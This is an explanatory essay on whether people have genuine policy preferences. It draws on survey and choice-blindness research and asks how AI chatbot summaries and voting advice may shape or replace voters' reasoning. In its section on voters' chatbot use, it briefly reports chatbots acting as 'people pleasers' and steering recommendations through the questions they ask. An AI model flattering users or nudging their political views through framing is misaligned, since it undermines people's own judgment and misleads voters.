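# Whether people know their own policy preferences, and when an AI summary replaces their reasoning

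## What is a preference on a policy question?

A policy preference is a person's leaning towards one course of public action over another, such as a carbon tax over none, or a bus lane over the parking spaces it would replace. Elections and opinion polls collect such preferences, and economists use them to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now collect them too. They train language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. Some voters also ask those chatbots for help with a ballot. People often haven't thought about a policy until someone asks them about it, but anyone who relies on their answer assumes they already had a preference to report.

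In an invented example, voters in a dry county must decide whether owners of unused rights to pump groundwater may sell them. Each right lets its holder pump a fixed volume from the aquifer every year, but some holders pump less than that, or nothing. If the measure passes, a farmer with an idle well could sell the right to a housing developer, or to a neighbour whose crops need more water. Supporters expect the water to go where people value it most. Opponents reply that the unpumped water was keeping up the level in everyone else's wells, and that the level may fall once a buyer starts pumping.

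Suppose a pollster calls a resident who has never heard of the measure, and she says she supports it. She then asks a chatbot about it and reads an AI summary, a short text in which a language model condenses an issue, a debate or a person's own remarks. The summary she reads has four sentences, mostly about owners' freedom to sell and the better use of water, with half a sentence on wells. When the pollster calls again, she gives the same answer, so the poll records no change, even though she now has a reason, which is that people should be free to sell what they own.

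Voting on an actual ballot can take much more work. Colorado's November 2026 ballot had 14 statewide measures, and according to CBS Colorado's *AI prompt aims to help voters understand Colorado's lengthy 2026 ballot* (2026), the official guide to them was about 130 pages long, the longest in more than 70 years.

### Attitude, belief and principle

The resident's attitude to the policy is that she supports it. Her belief about its effects is what she expects to happen if it passes, such as that water will move to better uses and the wells won't run dry. A principle is a general reason that a person applies across cases. It connects her belief to her attitude by determining which effects matter and whether they count for or against the policy.

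The distinction matters most when the facts change. Two of her neighbours might both say yes and both believe that the wells will hold. One reasons that owners may sell what is theirs. The other reasons that people left worse off by a decision should have a say in it, and thinks this one will leave nobody worse off. If a hydrologist then reports that shallow wells would drop by three metres, the first neighbour can go on saying yes, but the second has good grounds to switch to no, since the measure gives well owners no say. A pollster who recorded only attitudes would see that only the second neighbour had changed her answer, and would miss that both had kept to their principles.

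Conversely, two people on opposite sides of the measure may share a principle and disagree only about hydrology, so better measurements could lead them to agree. A person can also have an attitude based on very little. The resident's first yes, for example, may not have rested on any belief about aquifers.

### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they favour when asked. Both of the resident's answers qualify. Stated preferences are easy to collect and count, but a bare yes doesn't show why the person favours the policy, or whether they held that view before the phone call.

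A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply that they favour. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson. Choosing, unlike speaking, usually means giving something up, but a choice doesn't show the situation in which the person made it. Li writes that this can mislead because people choose on false information, limit their wants to what their circumstances allow, and trade one value against another in ways an observer cannot see. On policy questions, most people also never make a choice that would reveal their preference. A landowner who sells her pumping right shows that she wanted the money at that price, but she might still think that the county should forbid such sales. The nearest thing to a revealed preference about the measure is a vote, which is itself an answer to a question and is open to most of the same doubts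 as the telephone poll.

A considered preference is what a person favours after learning the relevant facts, weighing the trade-offs and hearing the main objections. It is close to what Li calls an ideal preference, the one a person would have if they were rational and informed, but it is less demanding. The resident could plausibly reach it in a few evenings. Philosophers disagree about how much reflection is enough and who decides which facts are relevant. An official who acts on what the resident would think after those evenings may also be overruling what she says now.

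### How software learns a preference

A preference-learning system is software that infers what people want from their answers, choices or ratings, then makes predictions or acts on what it inferred. Suppose the county's water agency wants rules for groundwater sales that residents would accept. It shows each resident two possible rules at a time and asks which is better: sales to anyone or only within the county, a cap on total pumping or a tax on each sale. The software gives each rule a score and adjusts the scores so that, as far as possible, the rule most people picked in each pair scores higher. It can then use the scores to predict how residents would choose between two rules that nobody has compared, and the agency can draft its regulations from those predictions.

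Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching materials, divides the work into four stages. The designers first decide whom to ask and how (elicitation). They then choose a model, which determines what patterns of answers the software can represent (learning). Next, they decide how much weight to give each person's answers (aggregation). Finally, they decide when the system should follow the result and when it should override it (decision). Chatbot developers use a version of the same process. Li describes them collecting rankings or comparisons of possible answers, from people or from other language models, and using these to train the model to give the preferred kind of answer.

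The software observes only behaviour at every stage, but its designers want to know about a state of mind. The Stanford materials give the example of an AI assistant that learns from 5,000 reviewers of scientific papers. One reviewer writes 800 words per paper and another writes 400. A designer might assume the first is more thorough and have the system learn more from that person. But the first is a professor with a light teaching load, and the second is a junior researcher who works 60-hour weeks and writes reviews at midnight. The materials use the term "revealed preference fallacy" for treating behaviour as true preference and ignoring the circumstances behind it.

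The resident's first yes could lead to the same mistake. The agency records it the same way as the yes of a farmer who has sat on the water board for ten years. An unsettled person's answers also may not fit the model. Li cites two experiments on choice under uncertainty in which about half of the participants chose in patterns that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Software like the agency's would still produce scores from such answers. How useful those scores are depends on how many of the answers reflected a view the person actually held.

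One remedy in the literature Li surveys is to record people's reasons along with their preferences, because nobody can tell from a preference alone whether it came from manipulation or addiction. This would help with the two neighbours, but less with the resident, because by her second call she has a reason to offer, in words very like the summary's.

### What voters use chatbots for

People use these systems in politics in three main ways, the simplest of which is to summarise an issue. Corky Kyle, a Colorado lobbyist, wrote a six-step prompt for voters facing that 130-page guide. They paste a measure's official wording into a chatbot and ask for plain English with the pros and cons. When CBS Colorado tried it on a measure about identification for mail ballots, ChatGPT's explanation was similar to the official one but simpler. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework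 with AI* (2026), Claude summarised a California campaign finance measure as giving candidates more funding choices, but the reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they bring different principles to mind, and a voter who sees only one may never think of the other.

Another use is to summarise the person's own view. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours on his porch talking through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. When he wondered aloud whether to go into his guiding principles, the chatbot offered to discuss them and to compare candidates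 on criteria he chose. Johnson found it useful, but also "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a voter can come away from such a conversation more confident without having learned more. The political theorist Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University suggested to Marketplace that voters instead ask a chatbot to help them question their own thinking, and make the decision themselves.

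The last use is to speak for a person, and some voters have used AI for part of this. Robert Siebelink, a Californian faced with 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) reports that he finished in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. He still marked the ballot himself. An AI representative, a model that votes, argues or answers for a particular person, would do that too.

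### How common this is

In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, found that about four in ten American adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them to get news. Far fewer used them for information about the midterm elections of 3 November. The best single figure is 8%, from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. Of that 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

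Other surveys have found much higher numbers. The National Conference on Citizenship, working with researchers from the Carter Center, found that 40% of Americans had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier, according to Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. Some of the rise may come from people looking things up just before voting. The gap between 8% and 40% is probably due more to how the questions were worded, since someone who says they haven't used AI for "election information" may still remember asking a chatbot about a polling place.

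Many more people come across AI summaries without looking for them. About 65% of Americans see them in search results at least sometimes, according to earlier polling cited in Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% expected to use Google Search, which often shows AI summaries at the top of the page. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 7% of adults had a good deal of trust in chatbots for information about government, the lowest share for any source it listed, although 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand.

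It is less clear whether chatbots reach the people whose views are least formed. In the May survey, 9% of voters undecided between the parties planned to use one, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. But several voters who spoke to NPR turned to chatbots for minor local races with little news coverage, and a person with firm party loyalties may well have no view on a county commissioner or on groundwater.

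Chatbots seem to recommend a vote more readily when the user has told them more. The Princeton researchers had 160 people put fixed questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Each request for voting advice named a single priority, such as the cost of living, and only 2 of 576 answers contained an outright recommendation. The researchers repeated the exercise after the election, asking whom the user should have voted for, and Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports 34 recommendations in 616 answers. In longer exchanges, however, journalists for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) posed as voters with stated political preferences and got lists of candidates from four of five chatbots within two or three prompts.

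A larger Yale University study had similar findings. It followed about 2,500 regular chatbot users as they questioned four systems about their Senate races, and 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) reports that once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers also observed that a chatbot's questions affect what users disclose, and therefore what it recommends.

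If a chatbot began by asking the resident whether people should be free to sell their property, she would probably say yes, and the chatbot could match her to a yes on the measure. If it began by asking whether neighbours should have a say when their wells are at risk, she might agree just as easily and end up with a no. Either way, she would have given her own answers and received advice that fitted them. This leaves open whether she had a preference before the questions began, and whose reasoning produced her final view.

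## Do people have a view before they are asked?

The groundwater resident may already have leaned towards yes when the pollster first called, or she may have made up an answer because the pollster wanted one. Political scientists have argued for more than sixty years about how to distinguish these cases and how much of what polls record as public opinion existed before the interview.

### Opinions on a law that did not exist

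One approach is to ask about something nobody can have a view on. Around 1980, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether they wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law he had invented for the survey. About a third gave a firm opinion for or against, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine article. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". The notice attributes them to social pressure, presumably because some people would rather answer than admit they don't know a law.

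The other two thirds did not take a side, so people don't offer an opinion on everything they are asked about. Those who did may have made a reasonable guess from the act's name. Someone who distrusts the government might guess that a "Public Affairs Act" gives it more to do, and so favour repeal. Their answer would reflect their attitude to government, but not an existing view of the act. Bishop's survey shows that people can give a firm answer without an earlier view, but not how often they do so about real policies, which they may have come across in the news or at work.

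### The same question two years later

For real policies, researchers can ask the same people again. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed University of Michigan interviews that put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse had no repeated interviews with members of Congress, but he estimated from their voting records that about 18 in 20 would have stayed on the same side.

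Party loyalty was much more stable than any policy opinion. Among the policy questions, answers were steadiest on school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans, where people could easily see who stood to gain or lose. They were least steady on whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private businessmen.

Gradual changes of mind do not seem to explain these people's answers. If opinions had been drifting, a person's 1958 answer should have predicted their 1960 answer better than their 1956 answer did, because there had been less time for drift. But the 1956 answers predicted just as well. Converse concluded that on each issue the public contained one group that had a fixed view and always repeated it, and another that answered as though flipping a coin. He called this the "black and white" model. Survey researchers call the second group's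 state a non-attitude. It is the extreme case of an unformed preference, where a person can answer a question but has no settled view on it.

He tested the model on the question about power and housing. If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer shouldn't help predict their third. The people who didn't switch are a mix of people with fixed views and people who happened to guess the same way twice, so their second answer should help somewhat. He measured this with a correlation, a number that is 1 when one answer predicts the other perfectly and 0 when it doesn't help at all. The model predicted 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

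Converse thought that people who guessed on one issue could still have opinions on others. He found that different controversies interested different people, so one man might follow civil rights closely while his neighbour cared about foreign aid. Each of the eight issues he studied had its own public. None of these publics included a clear majority of voters, and the one for power and housing included under 20%.

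### What a correlation of 0.4 can mean

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Christopher Achen (1975) estimated how much vague wording and answer categories would affect people's replies in the same interviews, and concluded that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. For example, someone who wants public power stations and private landlords has a clear view but no good way to express it when one question covers both power and housing. They might answer about electricity in one interview and about housing in the next. Achen also pointed out that the researchers had rewritten their questions for politicians, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

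Converse had expected this objection. He looked at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview and found that their answers on it were almost as stable as party loyalty. So the same question wording seemed to work well enough for people who cared about the subject.

The dispute was hard to settle because both accounts can produce the same numbers. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, the correlation between two interviews is the share of people who repeat their answer minus the share who switch. A correlation of 0.4 means that 70% repeat and 30% switch.

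Suppose first that 40% of people hold fixed views and the other 60% guess evenly. The 40% all repeat their answers, and half of the guessers, or 30% of the public, repeat theirs by luck, for a total of 70%. Now suppose instead that everyone holds a fixed view but the question measures it badly, with a reliability of 0.4. This means that 40% of the variation in answers comes from real differences between people's views. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two interviews is also 0.4. On a yes-or-no question, each interview then records a person's true side about 82% of the time. About 67% of people have their true side recorded twice and 3% have the wrong side recorded twice, so 70% again give the same answer both times.

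A third interview doesn't separate the two accounts. Both predict that 55% of people will give the same answer all three times, and both give the same figures for switchers (0) and non-switchers (0.57). The real questions offered five answers, which may be enough to distinguish the accounts, but a close fit to the black and white model is still weaker evidence for that model than it looks. A fourth interview does separate them, mainly because guessers are more likely to give two yeses and two noes.

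| Pattern of answers | 40% fixed views, 60% guessing | Everyone fixed, reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in two interviews | 70% | 70% |
| Same answer in three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| Same answer in four interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Two yeses and two noes in four interviews | 22.5% | 13.5% |

In 2001, Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi analysed surveys with four rounds of interviews. Freeder, Lenz and Turney reviewed the dispute and tried to resolve it in a 2019 article, *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*. They describe Hill and Kriesi's results as closer to the guessing account.

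### Whose answers change

In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same subject. If each question is vague in its own way, averaging should cancel much of the resulting error. They found that the averages were far more stable than single answers, and concluded that most people do have stable opinions, at least on broad subjects such as the economy.

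But averaging also cancels out guesses. In the example above, suppose the survey asks four questions on a subject instead of one. If everyone has a fixed view that the questions measure badly, the correlation between interviews rises from 0.4 to 0.73. It rises by the same amount if 40% of people have fixed views and 60% guess at every question, because the guessers' answers tend to cancel out and leave their averages near the middle of the scale. Freeder and colleagues therefore object that the gain in stability can't show whether the instability came from poor measurement or from guessing.

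Freeder and colleagues looked at whose answers changed between interviews. If vague questions were the main cause, everyone's answers should vary to a similar degree. Earlier researchers had compared people who knew a lot about politics with people who knew little, with mixed results. Freeder and colleagues focused on whether a person knew which party or candidate stood further to the left on the issue in question. They used American and British surveys from the 1970s onwards and averaged answers to four economic questions to reduce error. The correlation between interviews was 0.82 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.34 among people who got all four wrong.

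Both groups had answered the same questions, so vague wording is a poor explanation of the gap. The same person also tended to give steadier answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't, so the gap isn't just due to some people paying more attention to surveys.

On most issues, though, people who knew where the parties stood but disagreed with their own party also wavered a good deal. Abortion and marijuana were among the exceptions. By counting people who both knew the parties' positions and agreed with their own party, Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given issue, though most of their evidence concerns economic policy. They leave open whether these people chose a party because of the issue or adopted the party's view as a shortcut. Someone who adopted the party's view could give the same answer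 for twenty years without having worked out a reason for it.

This evidence favours Converse on the main point, because much of the instability is in people's opinions rather than in the questions. It gives less support to his idea that some people answer as if flipping a coin. Even the group that got every placement wrong had a correlation of 0.34, and pure guessing would have given zero, so these people seem to have had weak leanings. Weak leanings are also likely on the groundwater measure, since the parties may not have taken a position on it.

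### Answers from whatever comes to mind

In a footnote, Converse considered whether the random answers might come from people who cared about an issue but were torn exactly evenly between the two sides. He dismissed this as absurd, because it would require a large group of such people and almost nobody who leaned a little. Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) starts from a similar idea but doesn't require an exact balance.

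They call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and they assume that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. The groundwater resident might think that owners should be free to sell and that idle water does nobody any good, but also remember that her aunt's well went dry after a farm nearby drilled a deeper one. The pollster's question brings some of these considerations to mind. This is partly chance, but she is more likely to think of whatever she has thought about recently, including anything the pollster has just mentioned. She then averages the considerations that have come to mind and picks the answer that fits best. If only one occurs to her, she bases her answer on that.

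Zaller and Feldman illustrate this with a person for whom 80% of considerations point one way. If she answers each time from a single consideration, she will give her usual answer 80% of the time, and the same answer in two interviews 68% of the time. If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she will give her usual answer about 90% of the time, and the same answer in both interviews about 81% of the time. Her considerations are the same in both cases, but the second method reflects their balance more reliably. This would explain why people who follow politics tend to give steadier answers.

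It also offers a third way to explain the numbers in the earlier dispute. If 80% of the considerations favour yes for half the public and no for the other half, and everyone answers from one consideration drawn at random each time, the correlation between two interviews is 0.36. Everyone in this example leans one way or the other, and the question can be clear.

The model also accounts for order effects. In a Cold War survey, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When other respondents were first asked about letting American reporters into Russia, which most of them favoured, 73% were willing to let the communist reporters in. This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by wording, order or emphasis while the facts stay the same. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues in which such effects were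 concentrated among people with mixed feelings about an issue that was very important to them. Their answers moved by 19 percentage points on average. So a person can care a lot about an issue and still not have a settled view.

Zaller and Feldman looked at considerations more directly using a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and also asked people to say what came to mind. One teacher strongly favoured more spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher did not seem torn in either interview.

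When interviewers encouraged people to think aloud before they answered, about three quarters showed some conflict on each issue over the two interviews. Among people who gave their reasons just after answering, those whose remarks all favoured one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. The rate was 50% to 59% for those whose remarks were evenly balanced, although this group had only 7 to 11 people per issue. Conflict within a single interview hardly predicted who would switch answers. Asking people whether they feel sure is therefore unlikely to reveal an unformed preference, because the opposing consideration may not come to mind until another day.

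Thinking aloud was expected to make answers steadier by bringing more considerations to mind, but it didn't. Among the least informed people, the correlation between interviews for answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for those who thought aloud first and 0.68 for those who answered in the usual way. The comparison was unfair because only the usual version told people they could say they had no interest in the question. Many of the least informed did so, which probably removed some of the shakiest answers. But Zaller and Feldman also take seriously another explanation, from experiments by Tim Wilson and colleagues. When people have to give reasons, they tend to list those that are easy to put into words and leave out how they feel, so the extra considerations may be a biased sample. If so, telling people to think harder may not bring them closer to a settled view. A deliberative poll offers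 much more, including balanced material, experts to question and other people to discuss the issue with.

### When the form of the question changes the ranking

Even if what comes to mind varies randomly, a person's answers could still have a true average, which a pollster could find by asking often enough. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt that such an average always exists. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, partly from cues in the question, rather than recalling it from memory.

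The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in the early 1970s. In a made-up example like theirs, one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another offers a 10% chance of winning $90, so each pays $9 on average. Many people choose the first bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, many of the same people put a higher price on the second. They might want $8 for the first and $12 for the second, a pattern called preference reversal. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when naming a price in dollars.

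In most of these reversals, people choose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot. If the reversals were slips, they would go in both directions about equally often, and repeated questions would average them out. More careful measurement would still produce one ranking from choices and another from prices, and neither is obviously the real one.

People are more likely to have a moral view about a policy than about a 10% chance of $90. But a water agency could still run into the same problem if it asked some residents to choose between two rules for groundwater sales and asked others how much they would pay for each.

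### Stable values and new policies

If people construct many of their answers during the interview, a better questionnaire won't always uncover an existing preference. But constructed answers aren't necessarily arbitrary, and people won't necessarily accept whatever a pollster proposes. The psychologist Schwarz (2007) treats attitudes as judgments that people form on the spot, and argues that this view can explain stable answers as well as changeable ones. Someone who thinks of the same things each time will reach the same judgment, even if they work it out afresh.

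A person's values may also be more stable than their answers. The two groups in the survey on communist reporters had no obvious reason to differ in how much they cared about fair dealing between countries. Plausibly, most people in both groups valued it, but only one group had just been given a reason to apply it.

Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes on 19 topics in five studies and found that the more a person saw an attitude as a moral matter, the less it changed. This held even after they took account of how certain people were and how much they knew, although the effect varied by topic. But these were attitudes to particular topics, and general values may behave differently. Freeder and colleagues cite evidence that people's broad outlooks on policy, as surveys measure them, are less stable than their views on specific policies. Some people may therefore have unsettled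 values, as well as being unsure how to apply them.

The groundwater resident may nevertheless be in roughly that position. She could have believed for years that people should be free to sell what they own and that those harmed by a decision should have a say in it. She may never have had to choose between these principles until the measure appeared on her ballot. If a pollster called her ten times, she might answer yes seven times and no three times without changing her mind about either principle.

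## Can people tell which views are their own?

If the pollster asked the groundwater resident why she said yes, she would probably answer that people should be free to sell what they own. That might be her real reason, or it might be a sensible guess. People can hold a steady view and be wrong about where it came from, and they can sincerely claim a view they rejected ten minutes earlier. Psychologists have produced both mistakes in experiments, usually by influencing people in ways they didn't notice and then asking them to explain themselves.

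### Guessing at one's own reasons

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what led them to a judgment. When asked for their reasons, they look for a plausible cause, much as they would to explain a stranger's behaviour. They get it right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems likely to matter.

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

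Another study compared people's explanations of their own judgments with guesses by outsiders. Participants read a portfolio about a woman, judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and estimated how much various facts about her had affected each judgment. Other people, who hadn't seen the portfolio, guessed what effect such facts would have. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count, and inaccurate about the other three traits. This suggests the participants were relying on common sense about people in general. But critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants had some access to their own reasons.

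*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, raises another objection, that Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people knew what caused their decision, which is different from observing themselves decide. A shopper might correctly report that she compared two pairs, hesitated and chose the last one, without knowing that its position had swayed her. The objection narrows the conclusion but leaves most of the doubt about the groundwater resident, who may remember exactly what she thought as she read the AI summary and still not know how much its emphasis on owners affected her.

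Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know more than outsiders about their own feelings, plans and opinions. But people may not know how long they have held an opinion. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students about busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students into like-minded groups of three and added to each group a student they had secretly prepared to argue the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters remembered opposing busing all along, and none of the students said the discussion had changed their position. People asked whether a chatbot changed their mind could make the same mistake.

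### Defending an answer one never gave

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden, found a more direct way to test whether people recognise their own views. They alter a person's answer, present it as the original and ask the person to explain it. Many people who don't notice the change, which Johansson and Hall call choice blindness, go on to defend the altered answer.

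In the first experiment, participants looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features found only in the photograph they had rejected.

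People might care more about moral questions than about a stranger's face, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over a version with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. The participant's ratings stayed on the page but now applied to the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

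The researchers reversed two of each participant's answers, then asked the participant to read out and explain those two and one other. Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, including a few that they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three independent raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

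About half of the participants had rated statements of general principle, such as whether an action that may harm innocent people can be right. The others had rated statements about current controversies. Hall and colleagues found no reliable difference in how many reversals the two groups noticed.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried the method on voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. While each of 113 voters filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, a researcher secretly filled in a second copy with answers that put the voter in the opposite camp, then stuck it over the original. Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The researcher then added up the answers, and 92% of voters accepted a total that placed them in the opposite camp.

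Their voting intentions also moved, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points among 47 voters whose answers the researchers did not change. Ten per cent switched sides and 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided. The article's most striking figure is that 48% were open to changing coalition, but this includes people who were undecided from the start.

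In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result for votes. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people noticed 40% of the alterations, but nobody who favoured one candidate switched to the other. In an online version that 3,106 people finished, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some interviewees said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. In Sweden, about half of those who weren't swayed mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. This fits Converse's finding that party loyalty is steadier than opinions on policy. The resident may have no such loyalty to rely on when deciding about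 the groundwater measure.

### How long the change lasts

These experiments ended within minutes, and the researchers then explained the trick. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts by waiting a week before telling participants. Its two experiments had 372 participants in total, mostly young adults at Lund University. Participants rated policy statements on a tablet and then went over four of their answers with a researcher. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Some participants only read their answers out, and others also explained them. Both groups rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

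Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they accepted one, their later ratings moved towards it. Those who had only read the answer out shifted by about 20 points out of 100 within minutes and 10 points after a week, while those who had explained it shifted by about 30 and 20 points. A week later, between 41% and 47% of these ratings were on the opposite side from the original answer, compared with 12% to 17% of ratings that the software hadn't altered.

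These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect. People were more likely to accept an alteration when they had been less confident in their original answer, and such answers may drift anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including those that participants corrected on the spot, with all the unaltered ones, because the software chose which to alter at random. By that measure, the alterations moved ratings by 12 or 13 points within minutes and by roughly 5 to 7 points after a week. So the false feedback changed attitudes for at least a week, but Strandberg and colleagues didn't follow anyone for longer.

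They also conclude that arguing for the altered answer made the change larger, which is plausible but less certain. People who had to explain themselves corrected somewhat more alterations, so the ones they accepted may have been mostly on their weakest views. Across all altered answers, explaining made no statistically significant difference in either experiment.

Strandberg and colleagues don't regard the participants as irrational. A participant who rates a statement again has two pieces of evidence about her view: her memory of what she thought and the answer she saw on the screen. If she gives them equal weight, her new rating will fall about halfway between them, which is roughly where participants' ratings fell a few minutes later. Someone who reads an inaccurate AI summary of their own remarks is in a similar position, because the summary gives them a written record of a view they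 never expressed.

### Politeness, inattention and weak views

Some participants may have noticed an alteration and been too polite to mention it. In the park survey, the researchers tried to make corrections easy by saying that they had no political agenda and wouldn't judge anyone's opinions. Afterwards they asked increasingly direct questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then said they had been suspicious was counted as having noticed. The online experiment in Argentina provides better evidence because it had no interviewer, and participants still left 55% of the alterations unchanged. These alterations were fairly mild, though, because the software placed every altered answer just past the midpoint of the scale.

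Inattention is also unlikely to explain most of the results. Participants read the statements aloud, and in the park the researcher repeated what each answer meant before asking for reasons. People then gave reasons that suited the reversed statement, which would be hard to do without understanding it. But ability or memory may play some part. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people who did better on a short test of analytical reasoning corrected more alterations. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people remembered their answers better or had better connected beliefs. Forgetting a rating wouldn't fully explain the results, since someone with a clear view could reread the statement and see that the answer was wrong.

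The objection that people missed alterations to views they held weakly has more support. In the same two experiments, participants' average confidence in their original answer was 70 and 77 out of 100 for alterations they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. Zaller and Feldman's account may explain why people argued so fluently for these reversed answers, since a person with considerations on both sides of an issue can find reasons for either.

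People's confidence in a particular answer predicted whether they would notice an alteration much better than their general descriptions of themselves did. Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged missed as many alterations as other voters. Participants in the park missed 31% of reversals even when their answers were at the ends of the scale, where the change was greatest.

People noticed about 40% to 50% of the alterations in every political or moral experiment except the Swedish election survey, and their unaltered answers stayed much the same for a week. So it would be wrong to conclude that most political views are invented. Hall and colleagues considered treating any opinion that fails the test as unreal, but were reluctant to say that half of Swedes have no articulated view on the country's most prominent moral issues. Converse might have found that less surprising,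 since no issue he studied had a clear majority of people with fixed views. But missing one alteration doesn't show that a person has a non-attitude, and we can't tell from the experiments how many of the people who missed one have non-attitudes.

### Reactions to something new

A person can know all their current opinions and still not know how they will react to something they haven't experienced. An online forum post, *Preferences are confusing*, uses food as an example. Most people know whether they like steamed broccoli, but someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, can't find out by introspection whether they will like it. Their best option is probably to consider how often they have liked new foods, or to ask people with similar tastes.

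People can easily tell whether they like a food, because they have tried many foods and know within seconds. It is much harder to tell whether they like a job, because they have had few jobs to compare, the evidence takes months to arrive, and tiredness that seems to come from work may be due to mould in the apartment. One commenter on the post adds that people often have no preference about things they have never encountered.

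The groundwater resident faces the harder kind of problem. She can consider whether owners should be free to sell their water, but she may not know how she would feel if the farm next door did so and let its fields go dry. Looking inward more carefully won't settle that. She might learn more from people in a county that already allows such sales, especially if their lives and values are similar to hers.

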